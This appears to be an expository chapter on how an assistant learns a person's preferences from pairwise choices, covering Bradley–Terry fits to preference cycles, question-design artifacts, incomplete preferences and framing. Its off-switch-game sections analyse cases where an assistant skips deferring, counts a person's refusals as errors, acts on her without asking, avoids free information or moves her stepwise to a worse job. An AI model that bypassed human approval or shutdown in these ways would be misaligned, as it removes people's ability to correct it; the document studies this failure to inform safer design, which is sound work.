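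### When several parameters fit equally well

The argument above assumes that one candidate has a smaller divergence than all the others. Berk showed that the posterior need not converge if several candidates tie for the smallest.

This can happen in the restaurant example if Θ is small. Suppose the assistant considers only three candidates, with rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B from best to worst and a score gap of 1 between neighbours. If it asks about every pair equally often, the three are equally far from the person's choice rates by symmetry. The evidence for A-B-C over B-C-A then depends only on how many times A has won. Each win above half of A's comparisons adds 3 to the log odds in favour of A-B-C.

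With 1,000 questions about each pair, A appears in 2,000 comparisons and is expected to win 1,000. If A wins 1,010, the odds in favour of A-B-C over B-C-A are more than ten trillion to one. Chance often produces a difference this large, since the standard deviation of A's wins is about 18. As more answers come in, the more probable of these two rankings will switch repeatedly. At most times the assistant is almost certain of one ranking, but chance determines which one.

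In the rest of this example, the assistant uses a Bradley–Terry model with freely adjustable scores, which avoids this instability. Its log-likelihood has a single peak once one fixes the zero point of the scores, if the comparisons connect all the options and the best-fitting scores are finite. Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, found that exponential models, a class that includes Bradley–Terry, behave well under mild assumptions even when the models are wrong.

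### Predicted wins must equal observed wins

Let s_A, s_B and s_C be the scores, which equal β times the utilities, and let q_ij be the predicted chance that the person chooses i over j:

q_ij = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j))).

Suppose the assistant asks about i and j a total of n_ij times, and the person chooses i in y_ij of them. This pair contributes

y_ij·ln q_ij + (n_ij − y_ij)·ln(1 − q_ij)

to the log-likelihood. Raising s_i increases ln q_ij at the rate 1 − q_ij and changes ln(1 − q_ij) at the rate −q_ij. The contribution therefore changes at the rate

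y_ij(1 − q_ij) − (n_ij − y_ij)q_ij = y_ij − n_ij·q_ij.

At the peak, these rates must add up to zero over all the options j that the assistant has compared with i. Hence, for every option i,

Σ y_ij = Σ n_ij·q_ij.

The left side is the number of times option i won, and the right side is the number of wins the model predicts for it. The model has to match each option's total, but not the results for any particular pair. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, credit this form of the condition to Stephen Fienberg.

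The condition has a solution with finite scores unless the options can be divided into two groups where every option in one group won all its comparisons with the other group. The options in a cycle cannot be divided this way, because each has lost to one of the others and beaten another.

In the restaurant example with equal numbers of questions about each pair, A wins 80% of its comparisons with B and 20% of those with C, so it wins half overall, as do B and C. Equal scores predict that every option wins half of its comparisons, which satisfies the condition. The assistant therefore concludes that the person is exactly indifferent between the three restaurants.

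This is a poor account of her choices. If the assistant has to pick between A and B for her, it has no reason to prefer either, although she would choose A 80% of the time. The tie is easier to defend as a ranking. Spearing, Tawn and colleagues (2023), in *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data*, discuss three rock-paper-scissors players, one who always plays rock, one who always plays paper and one who always plays scissors. They argue that by symmetry the three have equal skill, so the Bradley–Terry model ranks them correctly. But the model also gives each player a 50% chance of winning any game, when the result is certain.

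The assistant cannot distinguish this person from people who choose very differently. Her answers affect the log-likelihood only through the sum of each option's wins multiplied by its score. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) explains that reversing all three choices in a cycle of A over B, B over C and C over A leaves every option's number of wins unchanged. The assistant would therefore reach the same posterior for a person with the opposite cycle, who usually chooses B over A, C over B and A over C. It would also reach that posterior for a person who tosses a coin every time, if her coin gave each restaurant the same number of wins.

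If the assistant also had to infer β, the tie could mean either that the person is indifferent or that β is zero, in which case her answers are random and reveal nothing about her utilities. Both explanations predict that she is equally likely to choose either option in every pair, so no number of further answers could distinguish them.

The tie is unlikely to be exact. With 1,000 questions about each pair, chance would typically leave gaps of a few hundredths between the estimated scores. An assistant that maximises expected utility would then always choose the restaurant with the highest average score. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in language models. When preferences form a symmetric cycle, randomness in training would probably give one answer a slightly higher reward, and further training would push the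 model towards that answer even though it is no better than the others.

### Equal comparisons and the Borda count

When the assistant asks about every pair equally often, the scores rank options by their average chance of beating the others. An option's predicted number of wins rises with its score, so under the fitting condition, the option with more wins must have the higher score. This ranking is called the Borda count, after a voting rule in which each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it.

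*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves this for choices that depend on something the learner cannot see, such as who is answering or what that person has in mind. One example is the professor from the previous section, whose preferred meeting place depends on where she teaches. Each place wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other, so each wins half overall. An assistant that does not know where she is teaching will conclude that she is indifferent, although she has a definite ranking on any given day.

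The Borda count can go against the person's usual choices even when there is no cycle. Maura-Rivero and colleagues give an example with five people and three colours. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue beats both red and green by three votes to two, yet red receives 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. Red wins because everyone prefers it to green, and blue would be ahead if green were removed.

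The same figures could describe one person who has the first ranking on two days out of five and the second on the other three. She usually prefers blue to red, blue to green and red to green. These preferences are transitive, but the assistant still learns that red is best. For the assistant to be accurate, her odds must also multiply along a chain of options, as they do in the Boltzmann model, so that her odds of choosing blue over green equal her odds of choosing blue over red times her odds of choosing red over green.

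### How the choice of questions creates a ranking

Suppose the assistant asks 200 questions about A and B, 100 about B and C, and 100 about C and A, and the person chooses at the same rates as before. A now wins 160 + 20 = 180 of its 300 comparisons, B wins 40 + 80 = 120 of 300, and C wins 20 + 80 = 100 of 200.

C wins half of its comparisons and meets A and B equally often. The fitting condition then puts its score exactly halfway between theirs. Let d be the gap between A and C, which is also the gap between C and B. Matching A's 180 wins requires

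200·σ(2d) + 100·σ(d) = 180,

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the logistic function. The solution is d ≈ 0.244. The assistant therefore ranks A over C over B, with gaps of about 0.24.

| Choice | Person's actual rate | Prediction, all pairs asked equally | Prediction, A–B asked twice as often | Prediction, C–A never asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 80% | 50% | 62% | 80% |
| B over C | 80% | 50% | 44% | 80% |
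| C over A | 80% | 50% | 44% | 6% |

With the extra questions about A and B, the assistant predicts that the person will choose A over C, and C over B, 56% of the time each. She actually makes each of these choices 20% of the time. If the assistant had to choose for her between A and C, or between B and C, it would do worse than a coin toss.

The ranking is purely an artifact of how many questions are asked about each pair. The person's choice rates are the same in both designs and symmetric between the three restaurants. But A's most favourable comparison comes up more often, and so does B's least favourable. Spearing and colleagues describe the same effect for rock-paper-scissors. If rock and scissors meet more often than the other two pairs, the Bradley–Terry model ranks rock first, which they call an "illusory ranking".

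A designer could obtain any order by changing the mix of questions. Asking twice as often about B and C gives B over A over C, and asking twice as often about C and A gives C over B over A. Asking half as often about one pair gives one of the three remaining orders, depending on the pair. If the assistant asks about A and B ten times as often as the other pairs, its prediction for A over C rises to 64%, but the prediction stays below two thirds however often it asks about A and B.

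The assistant's confidence can change just as sharply. Suppose it starts with even odds between all three scores being equal and a ranking in which A scores 0.244 above C and C scores 0.244 above B. After 100 questions about each pair, answered at the person's usual rates, the odds are about 84 to 1 in favour of equal scores. Another 100 questions about A and B, answered at the same 80% rate, change the odds to about 1,400 to 1 in favour of the ranking. The extra answers only confirm a rate already visible in the data, but in this model they also count as evidence about C. By then the assistant is about 94% sure that A is better than C.

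Leaving out a pair is even worse. If the assistant never asks about C and A, it sees only that the person chooses A over B and B over C 80% of the time. Scores 1.39 apart fit those answers perfectly. Each of the two choices has odds of 4 to 1, so the model predicts odds of 16 to 1 for A over C, or 94%. No test on this data, including those in White's paper, would detect that the model is misspecified, because it has no error on any pair the assistant has asked about. In the other two designs, even a simple comparison of predicted and observed rates would reveal the problem.

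Weighting each pair equally, however often the assistant asked about it, would remove the false ranking in the second design. But it would restore the tie, with its incorrect prediction of 50% for every pair, and would not help with pairs that have no answers. Equal coverage is also hard to achieve when an assistant learns while helping. The assistant has little reason to offer options it already estimates to be poor, so the comparisons it sees depend partly on its earlier estimates.

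### Separating a ranking from a cycle

Scores can express only some of the patterns in pairwise data. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) shows how to separate these patterns from the rest using the Hodge decomposition, a tool from geometry that needs only ordinary algebra in this setting.

For each pair, let Y_ij be the logarithm of the odds that the person chooses i over j. It is positive if she usually chooses i, and Y_ji = −Y_ij. In a Bradley–Terry model, Y_ij is simply s_i − s_j. Going round a loop of three options, the scores cancel:

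(s_A − s_B) + (s_B − s_C) + (s_C − s_A) = 0.

The sum Y_AB + Y_BC + Y_CA, called the curl, therefore measures what no set of scores can reproduce. When the data cover all pairs and each pair counts equally, the decomposition first gives each of the N options a score equal to the sum of its log-odds against the others, divided by N. The differences between these scores are the gradient part of the data, which is the least-squares fit to the log-odds. Subtracting these differences from the log-odds leaves the cyclic part, in which each option's log-odds against the others add up to zero.

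In the restaurant example, Y_AB, Y_BC and Y_CA are all ln 4, or about 1.39. A's score is (1.39 − 1.39)/3 = 0, and the same holds for B and C. The gradient part is therefore zero, and the data consist entirely of the cyclic remainder. The curl is 3 ln 4 ≈ 4.16.

Most cycles would combine a part explained by scores with a cyclic part. Suppose the person chose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 80% and C over A 60%. The log-odds would be 2.20, 1.39 and 0.41, and the scores would be about 0.60 for A, −0.27 for B and −0.33 for C. The two parts are orthogonal, so their sums of squares add up to the total, and the cyclic part accounts for about 77% of it here. Jiang and colleagues propose the size of the cyclic part as a "certificate of reliability" for a ranking. A small cyclic part means the scores describe most of the data, while a large one means there may be no reasonable overall ranking.

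The room for cyclic patterns grows quickly with the number of options. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) compares the model's n − 1 free parameters with the n(n − 1)/2 choice probabilities it has to describe. With three options, the model has two parameters for three probabilities, and the missing dimension is the curl. With ten options, it has nine parameters for 45 probabilities, which leaves 36 dimensions that scores cannot represent. People's choices may not vary along those dimensions, but the model would discard any variation that did occur there.

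The decomposition also helps to explain the false ranking. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that when all choices are close to 50–50, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are the weighted least-squares fit to the log-odds, with each pair weighted by how often it appears. For the restaurants, with A and B asked about twice as often, this approximation gives gaps of 0.28, close to the exact 0.24 even though 80% is not close to 50%. With unequal weights, the gradient part of the same symmetric log-odds is no longer zero, so how much of a person's behaviour counts as a ranking depends on how often the assistant asked about each pair.

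Even with equal numbers of questions, the Bradley–Terry fit does not in general recover the gradient part. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, point out that the fit minimises Kullback–Leibler divergence between probabilities, whereas the decomposition applies to log-odds. The two can therefore rank different options first. Suppose a person chooses A over B 99% of the time, C over A 70% and C over B 60%. C wins 65% of its comparisons on average and A wins 64.5%, so the Bradley–Terry model puts C slightly ahead, in line with the person's usual choices. On the log-odds scale, A's 99% win rate over B counts for much more, so the gradient part gives A a score of 1.25 and C a score of 0.42, even though the person usually chooses C over A.

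Okahara and colleagues use the decomposition to build a model that estimates both parts. It is one of several models that add a cyclic term to the scores. An assistant with ordinary scores could still calculate the remainder as a warning sign if it has answers for enough pairs to form loops. The design that left out the pair C and A has no loop, so its remainder is zero.

### When cycles leave the top of the ranking intact

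A person can have cyclic preferences among some options and still have a clear favourite. Suppose a fourth restaurant, D, beats each of the other three 90% of the time. If the assistant asks about each pair equally often, it gives A, B and C equal scores, as before, and scores D 2.20 higher. Its predictions for D are exactly right. The cyclic part accounts for about 28% of the total sum of squares, but none of it involves D. If the assistant asks about A and B twice as often, it again ranks A above C and C above B, with gaps of a little over 0.2, but D still leads each of them by about 2 or more.

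Jiang and colleagues describe a similar pattern in a group of food lovers. The group may have no consistent order among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or among caviar, foie gras and truffles, yet almost all its members prefer anything in the second set to anything in the first. To detect this pattern, Jiang and colleagues split the cyclic remainder into two further parts. One comes from loops of three options that people have compared with one another, and the other comes from longer loops that do not break up into such triangles. They suggest that when the first part dominates, the ranking is reliable for options that are far apart in it but doubtful for those close together.

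That is only a rough guide. If the data cover every pair, every longer loop breaks up into triangles and the second part is always zero, wherever the inconsistency lies. Tversky's gambles had the opposite pattern to the foods. The student chose fairly consistently between neighbouring gambles, and the reversal came between the two ends of the series. Finding out whether a cycle affects the top of a ranking requires checking which triangles have a large curl, because the total size of the remainder does not show this.

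The harm from the false order among A, B and C also depends on which options the assistant can choose. The order does the person no harm as long as D is open. If D is closed one evening, the assistant that asked more often about A and B will recommend A, even though the person would choose C over A four times out of five.

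## What the assistant learns when the options are incomparable

A person deciding between a career in law and one in music may have no preference between them. If she has to pick one anyway, the assistant treats her choice like any other and infers a utility for each career. This differs from a preference cycle, where each choice can express a real preference even though the choices are inconsistent with one another.

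### Several utility functions instead of one

Economists represent incomplete preferences with a set of utility functions. A person prefers x to y only if every function in the set ranks x higher. If the functions rank them differently, the options are incomparable for her. Suppose her options are her current job in law, the same job with a raise, and a job in music. Of her two utility functions, u₁ gives more weight to enjoying her work and u₂ gives more weight to security.

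| Option | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Law (A) | 0 | 0 |
| Law with a raise (A⁺) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Music (B) | 3 | −2 |

Both functions rank A⁺ above A, so she prefers A⁺. But u₁ ranks music above both law jobs and u₂ ranks it below both, so she cannot rank music against either. The raise improves the law job but does not make her prefer it to music, as in the small-improvement argument.

Preferences of this kind are always transitive. If every function ranks x above y and y above z, every function also ranks x above z. Extra utility functions can therefore represent missing preferences but not preference cycles.

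Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a version of expected utility theory for people who cannot rank every pair of options. He thought completeness was perhaps the most questionable axiom of the standard theory. His approach uses a single function that gives x a higher number than y whenever the person prefers x to y. Because x can also get the higher number when she cannot rank the two, a higher number does not imply a preference. In a correction with the same title, Aumann (1964) reported that one of the original theorems was false as stated, though true if a finite number of linear functions define the preferences.

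A set of utility functions can also show which preferences are missing. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that such a set exists if preferences over lotteries satisfy the standard axioms other than completeness and the prizes form a compact metric space, as any finite list of prizes does. The person then finds one lottery at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set.

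Her preferences do not determine how to combine these functions into one. With equal weights, music and A⁺ both score 0.5. But doubling every value of u₁ changes none of her preferences, and with equal weights music then scores 2 and A⁺ scores 0.8. An assistant that knew all her preferences would still have no basis for saying which job is better for her overall.

### Options that are too close to tell apart

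A person may also be unable to choose because two options are nearly equal. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, distinguish this from incomparability due to several utility functions. In their model of limited discrimination, the person has one utility function but notices a difference in utility only if it exceeds a threshold k. She picks x over y if u(x) > u(y) + k, picks y if u(y) > u(x) + k, and otherwise cannot choose.

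The assistant may need two raises to tell which model is right, because a person who overlooks small differences can show the same pattern after one. Suppose she prefers A⁺ to A, and prefers A⁺⁺, which adds a second raise, to A⁺. In the threshold model, A⁺⁺ must then be more than 2k above A, so no option can be within k of both. If she still cannot rank music against either A or A⁺⁺, she does not have a single utility function with a fixed threshold.

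In the example above, a second raise of the same size gives A⁺⁺ utilities of 1.2 and 0.8. Music is still ahead on u₁ and behind on u₂, so she remains unable to choose. Under the threshold model, a raise of 2k is always enough to settle the choice. With several utility functions, the raise must outweigh music's lead on the function that favours it most.

If the assistant forces a person to choose between options she finds hard to compare, her choices can vary from one occasion to the next, either because she can't detect small differences in value or because she has conflicting utility functions. Treating this variation as noise does little harm when the options are nearly equal to her, but when her utility functions conflict, it can hide a large loss under one of them.

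### The off-switch game as a signalling game

In the original off-switch game, the assistant simply starts with some belief about the action's utility. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, added the step in which it learns that belief from the person's choices. A signalling game is one in which an informed player sends a message and an uninformed player responds to it. Their version runs as follows:

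1. Chance determines the person's utility function and the errors she will make.
2. She sends the assistant a message, which consists of her choices between various options.
3. The assistant updates its beliefs about her utility function, then implements a new option x, does nothing, or defers.
4. If it defers, she either approves x or switches the assistant off and keeps the status quo, o.

The assistant represents its beliefs with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole functions under which the utilities of any finite list of options are jointly normal. The person's errors are normal too, with standard deviation η for each option. She therefore chooses x over o with probability

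Φ((u(x) − u(o)) / (√2·η)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. This curve is close in shape to the logistic curve of the Boltzmann choice model.

Their Proposition 1 covers four cases:

| | The assistant is certain of her utility | The assistant is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| **She makes no errors** | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is optimal |
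| **She makes errors** | Deferring is never optimal | Deferring may or may not be optimal |

The column for a certain assistant agrees with Corollary 1 of the original game. The rest follows from one formula. Let m be the assistant's estimate of u(x) − u(o), let v be the standard deviation of that estimate, and let r² = v² + 2η². Rearranging the payoffs in the paper gives a version of the earlier formula for normally distributed beliefs:

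Δ = (v²/r)·φ(m/r) − |m|·Φ(−|m|/r),

where φ is the standard normal density. If she makes no errors, the first term is always at least as large as the second. If the assistant is certain, v is zero and only the second term remains.

For example, suppose the assistant estimates that x is 0.5 better than the status quo and that η = 1. If it is certain of this estimate, Δ is about −0.18 and it implements x without asking. If its estimate has a standard deviation above about 0.92, Δ is positive and it defers.

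Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations. In each, they drew a utility function at random, generated 30 noisy choices from it with η = 1, and had the assistant choose between acting, doing nothing and deferring. They compared four ways of estimating the utility function. One produced only a point estimate, the single most probable function, which they liken to training a neural network. The other three approximated the whole posterior with increasing accuracy. The assistant never deferred when it used the point estimate. It did defer with the other three methods, which led to similar decisions.

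The simulations illustrate the theorem but aren't independent evidence for it, since a point estimate has v = 0 by definition. They are more informative about the approximations, where even a rough estimate of uncertainty restored some deference. But every simulated person had a single utility function, so the results don't show what happens when options are incomparable.

Benavoli and colleagues also argue that the person has no reason to send a dishonest message, because the assistant is trying to maximise her utility. This assumes that she can send an honest one, but if the assistant's questions require her to pick one of two options, she cannot report that she is unable to rank them.

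### How forced choices come to look like mistakes

In the December paper, Benavoli and colleagues model how such a person might answer when she has to. She combines her two functions into one, with weight w on u₁ and 1 − w on u₂. She cannot apply exactly the same weight every time, so w is drawn from a Beta distribution, which in this case is bell-shaped between 0 and 1. The distribution has mean t and strength s, and the higher s is, the less w varies.

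Let d₁ and d₂ be the differences between x and y under the two functions. She chooses x if

w·d₁ + (1 − w)·d₂ > 0.

For large s, the left side is approximately normal. Its mean is the weighted gap, t·d₁ + (1 − t)·d₂, and its standard deviation is τ·|d₁ − d₂|, where τ² = t(1 − t)/s. Lemma 4 follows:

P(x over y) ≈ Φ( (t·d₁ + (1 − t)·d₂) / (τ·|d₁ − d₂|) ).

This has the same form as the choice probability of a person with one utility function who makes errors, except that the noise depends on the pair of options. The noise is large when the utility functions disagree strongly about the pair and small when they nearly agree.

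For the three jobs with t = 0.5 and s = 20, τ is about 0.112. Music differs from A by +3 and −2, so the weighted gap is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.56. She chooses music with probability Φ(0.89), or about 81%. Under the exact Beta distribution, she chooses music whenever w is above 0.4, which also happens about 81% of the time.

A⁺ differs from A by +0.6 and +0.4. The weighted gap is again 0.5, but the standard deviation is only 0.022, so the formula gives a probability indistinguishable from 100%. The true probability is exactly 100%, because A⁺ scores higher than A under every possible weight.

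An assistant that assumes constant noise cannot recover these equal gaps. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, a choice rate of 81% implies a utility gap of about 1.5, and a choice rate of 100% implies an infinite gap. If the assistant asks only about A and A⁺, its estimate of the gap between them therefore keeps growing with each answer, limited only by its prior. Changing β does not help, because it rescales every inferred gap by the same factor.

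The error also affects the ranking. Music differs from A⁺ by +2.4 and −2.4, so the weighted gap is zero and she picks each one half the time. If the assistant asks about all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores put A⁺ about 0.32 above music and music about 2.13 above A.

| Choice | Person's actual rate | Assistant's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A⁺ over music | 50% | 58% |
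| Music over A | 81% | 89% |
| A⁺ over A | 100% | 92% |

The assistant concludes that law with a raise (A⁺) is better than music. The person has no such preference, and the two jobs are equal even on the weighted sum she uses to answer. A⁺ ranks higher only because she always chooses it over A but sometimes chooses A over music. If the assistant had asked only about A⁺ and music, it would have found a tie, so the ranking is an artifact of including A in the questions, even though A is worse than A⁺ under both functions.

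A learner that used the formula in Lemma 4 could avoid this error and estimate the weighted sum correctly. Whether that sum is her utility depends on what t represents, which the assistant cannot infer from her forced choices. Benavoli and colleagues describe t as the weight she intends to use. If she intends to give both functions equal weight, she has a complete ranking, and her answers are noisy reports of it. If she uses a weight only because the assistant makes her answer, the weighted sum describes how she chooses between options she cannot rank.

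The mistake matters for control because the assistant will treat some refusals as errors. Suppose it is considering moving her from her current job, A, to music, and is certain that the weighted gap between them is 0.5. Acting at once is worth 0.5. If it defers, she approves 81% of the time and it counts the other 19% as mistakes, so deferring is worth only 0.41. The assistant therefore moves her without asking, although u₂ ranks music well below A.

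Benavoli and colleagues conclude that a certain assistant will always avoid supervision by a rational person who has to make forced choices. "Always" is slightly too strong, because the person never refuses the raise, so an assistant that understood how her noise varies would do equally well by deferring when it proposes the raise. The problem arises when the functions conflict.

They also call current methods of aligning language models flawed from the start, because raters usually have to choose one of two answers. Lemma 4 shows how this forced choice could mislead a model trained on the ratings. It doesn't estimate how often raters find two answers incomparable, or how well a randomly varying weight describes their choices when they do.

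### Letting the person say that she cannot choose

The natural remedy is to let the person pick both options when she cannot rank them. Benavoli and colleagues show that an assistant can learn from such answers. They simulated a person with two utility functions over options represented by numbers from 1 to 9. When offered 2.8 and 6.8, she picks only 6.8, which is better under both functions. When offered 5.2 and 6.8, she picks both, because 6.8 is slightly better under the first function and 5.2 is much better under the second. From 100 choices among 60 options, the assistant recovered both functions, up to changes of scale that preserve the order of the options.

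This was an easier task than learning from a real person, since the model already assumed two functions and the person followed the assumed choice rule. But it shows that an assistant can still use Bayesian learning when options are incomparable, by keeping a probability distribution over pairs of functions instead of single functions.

Each of the assistant's moves now has two expected utilities, one for each function. One move dominates another if it is better under both. The paper also considers a second criterion, which keeps any option that is best under at least one function. With only two options and no ties, this gives the same result as dominance. If the assistant defers, the person approves x if it dominates the status quo and otherwise keeps the status quo. This rule is an addition, because the February paper did not specify what happens when neither option dominates.

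Proposition 5 states that deferring to a rational person is never dominated, whether or not the assistant is certain of her utilities. Benavoli and colleagues take this to restore the result for a single utility function. The claim is correct when the assistant is certain. If x dominates the status quo, she approves it, and deferring gives the same result as acting. If x does not dominate, she keeps the status quo, and acting is worse than the status quo under at least one utility function or no better under either.

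But "not dominated" is weaker than "optimal". Suppose the assistant knows that music is worth +3 and −2 relative to her current job. Deferring gives her 0 and 0, because she turns music down. Neither result dominates the other, so the theory permits both deferring and moving her to music without asking. Allowing incomparability removes the assistant's reason to override her, since acting no longer looks better overall, but it doesn't give the assistant a reason to defer. Benavoli and colleagues say that the assistant remains undecided in such cases and takes no action, but that rule does not follow from dominance alone.

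For an uncertain assistant, Proposition 5 is false as stated. Suppose the assistant is considering a new job for her and thinks two cases equally likely:

| | Change in u₁ | Change in u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| First case | +3 | −1 |
| Second case | −1 | +3 |
| Average if the assistant acts | +1 | +1 |
| Average if it defers | 0 | 0 |

In both cases one function ranks the new job below her current one, so she is certain to refuse it. Deferring therefore changes nothing under either function, while acting gives an average gain of 1 under each. Acting dominates deferring, even though she makes no errors and the assistant knows she would refuse.

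The counterexample also holds with more than two cases. Suppose the assistant's beliefs about the two changes are independent and normal, each with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, as a Gaussian process allows. Acting is worth 1 under each function, while deferring is worth about 0.91, because she refuses some proposals that would bring a large gain under one function and a small loss under the other.

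The proof fails because it applies the argument for one utility function to each function separately. That argument relies on a rational person always ending up with the larger of u(x) and u(o). For it to hold for two functions, deferring would have to give her the larger value under both at once. In the first case of the table, that means gaining 3 under u₁ and losing nothing under u₂, which neither job offers. The proof works if the assistant is sure that one option dominates the other and is unsure only which one, but then the options are comparable.

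The averages also depend on scale, but her answers reveal only the order of the options under each function. The loss of 1 in the table could equally be a loss of 4. The average change from acting would then be −0.5 under both functions, and deferring would dominate acting. Whether the assistant asks her could therefore depend on the scale built into its starting beliefs.

The result also depends heavily on her rule of keeping the status quo. With the same two utility functions, she stays in whichever job she already has, law or music, even though she does not prefer it to the other. This may be sensible caution, but an assistant that does not know the rule could mistake it for a strong preference for her current job.

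### Imprecise probabilities and unwanted information

Incomplete preferences can come from beliefs as well as from values. Someone may know exactly how much she would enjoy success in music but be unable to put a definite probability on achieving it. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2012) calls this indecisiveness in beliefs and represents it with a set of probability distributions and one utility function. Indecisiveness in tastes, as in the examples above, calls for one probability distribution and a set of utility functions.

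Neth raises the possibility that the assistant's own beliefs are indecisive. Its designers might want it to use a set of probabilities when it has too little evidence for a single one. But such an agent may refuse even free information, and deference depends on the assistant valuing what it can learn from the person.

For example, suppose Rob, the assistant in the hotel example, thinks booking is equally likely to be worth +30 or −20 to Alice. Booking is worth 5 on average, so he would book. He could first listen to a remark from her about the hotel, but he doesn't know how likely she is to be sincere rather than joking, and any probability from 0 to 100% seems possible to him.

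If Alice says the hotel sounds lovely, the probability that she would like it equals the probability that she is sincere, which could be anything. If she says it sounds awful, the range is the same. Suppose Rob judges each option by its worst case across that range. After either remark, booking has a worst case of −20, so he does nothing and gets 0. If he does not listen, he books and gets 5 on average, so he prefers not to hear her. An agent with precise probabilities that maximises expected utility would never prefer to avoid a free remark if it was sure to update on it correctly.

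One response is to avoid building assistants with imprecise probabilities. Neth accepts that this is reasonable but points out that many people are themselves cautious when they don't know the odds, and they may want an assistant that shares their caution.

Benavoli and colleagues reply that the objection confuses how an assistant learns with what it learns about. An assistant can use ordinary Bayesian updating, with precise probabilities, to learn that a person's preferences are incomplete. Their simulated person with two utility functions is an example. They see no inherent problem with precise learning, but they consider it unrealistic to assume that one precise utility function can describe the person.

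This is a good answer to the suggestion that incomplete preferences require imprecise probabilities. It does not change what would happen if designers did build an assistant with imprecise probabilities, which was Neth's concern. Precise probabilities also do not remove the problem once the assistant has several utility functions to satisfy. In the counterexample to Proposition 5, the assistant has precise probabilities and expects a gain of 1 under both utility functions if it acts without learning more. If it first learns which case is true, it finds that the new job and the current one are incomparable. If it then keeps the status quo, as the person would, it gains nothing, so it expects to do better by not learning which case is true.

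The assistant could avoid that result by choosing any option that is not dominated, but this would allow it to harm the person in stages. If she starts in law with a raise, it could move her to music, since neither job dominates the other, and then to law without the raise, for the same reason. She would end up in a job that is worse than her original one under both of her utility functions.

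## What the assistant learns when choices depend on framing and context

A person may choose differently when someone rewords a question, preselects an answer or adds another option to the menu. The assistant's utility function doesn't include these factors, so the assistant attributes the difference to the options themselves. The assistant often decides how to present the question, so it can also affect the answers it learns from.

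### Choice with frames

In *(A, f)*, Salant and Rubinstein (2008) write a person's choice as c(A, f), where A is the menu and f is the frame. A frame is information she can observe that affects her choice but should make no difference to a rational assessment of the options. Examples include the order of candidates on a ballot and the product an online shop selects by default.

The designer of an assistant has to judge which features of a situation belong to the options and which to the frame, because the mathematics doesn't distinguish them. For example, a matchmaker may pick different men from the same group for different women. The formula fits, with the woman as f, but Salant and Rubinstein exclude such cases because a match with a different woman is a different outcome.

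In their model of defaults, each option x has a utility u(x) and a bonus b(x) that it gains when it is the default. The person keeps the default if its utility plus its bonus is at least as high as the utility of every other option. Otherwise she picks the option with the highest utility.

An observer who cannot see the frame may learn very little. Salant and Rubinstein describe a person who ranks x above y above z, but takes the best option when she is in a good mood and the worst when she is in a bad one. If both moods are equally common, she picks each option in any pair half the time, and an assistant that asks about pairs will conclude that she is indifferent between all three. From the full menu, she picks x and z half the time each and never picks y. An assistant that always offers the full menu will therefore keep lowering its score for y, although y is in the middle of her ranking.

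### Averaging over frames

Suppose the assistant repeatedly asks about the same two options without recording the frame. Frame f occurs in a share w_f of the questions, and in that frame the person picks the first option with probability p_f. If the assistant's model predicts q, the expected log-likelihood of an answer is

Σ w_f·[p_f·ln q + (1 − p_f)·ln(1 − q)] = p̄·ln q + (1 − p̄)·ln(1 − q), where p̄ = Σ w_f·p_f.

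This is highest when q equals p̄, so the best-fitting parameter reproduces the person's average choice rate, with each frame weighted by how often it occurred. The assistant converges to the best-fitting parameter, as it would under any other misspecification.

The disease problem from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) shows how much the weights can matter. 72% of participants chose the sure programme when the question described lives saved, and 22% did when it described deaths. Suppose an assistant asks many people like these the question and pools their answers.

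| Share of questions that describe lives saved | Average rate for the sure programme | Learned utility gap (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22% | −1.27 |
| 50% | 47% | −0.12 |
| 80% | 62% | +0.49 |
| 100% | 72% | +0.94 |

If the questions are split evenly between the two wordings, the assistant concludes that the gamble is slightly better. If 80% of them use the "lives saved" wording, it concludes that the sure programme is better. The conclusion switches when that wording makes up 56% of the questions. After 10,000 answers, the assistant would be almost certain of whichever conclusion the mix produced, even though the people and their responses to each wording are the same in both cases.

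The same calculation applies to an assistant with only one user, if her own choice rates vary with the wording.

Frames can also create an apparent preference cycle. Suppose a person values health plans A, B and C equally, but being the default adds one unit to a plan's utility. With β = 1, she picks the default from a pair 73% of the time. If a website preselects A when it offers A and B, B when it offers B and C, and C when it offers C and A, her choices form a cycle. If the website instead preselects A whenever it is on offer, and preselects B and C equally often when it offers those two, the assistant learns that A is a full unit better than the others, because it mistakes the default bonus for part of the plan's own utility.

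### What recording the frame can and cannot fix

An assistant that records the default can correct for some of this. With β = 1, the log-odds of choosing x over y are u(x) − u(y) + b(x) when x is the default, and u(x) − u(y) − b(y) when y is. Their average is

u(x) − u(y) + [b(x) − b(y)]/2.

If both options gain the same bonus from being the default, the bonuses cancel and the average equals the utility gap. If being the default helps one option more than the other, an error remains no matter how many answers the assistant collects. Questions with no default could remove the error if the person answers them based on utility alone. It is less clear what a neutral question would be in the disease problem.

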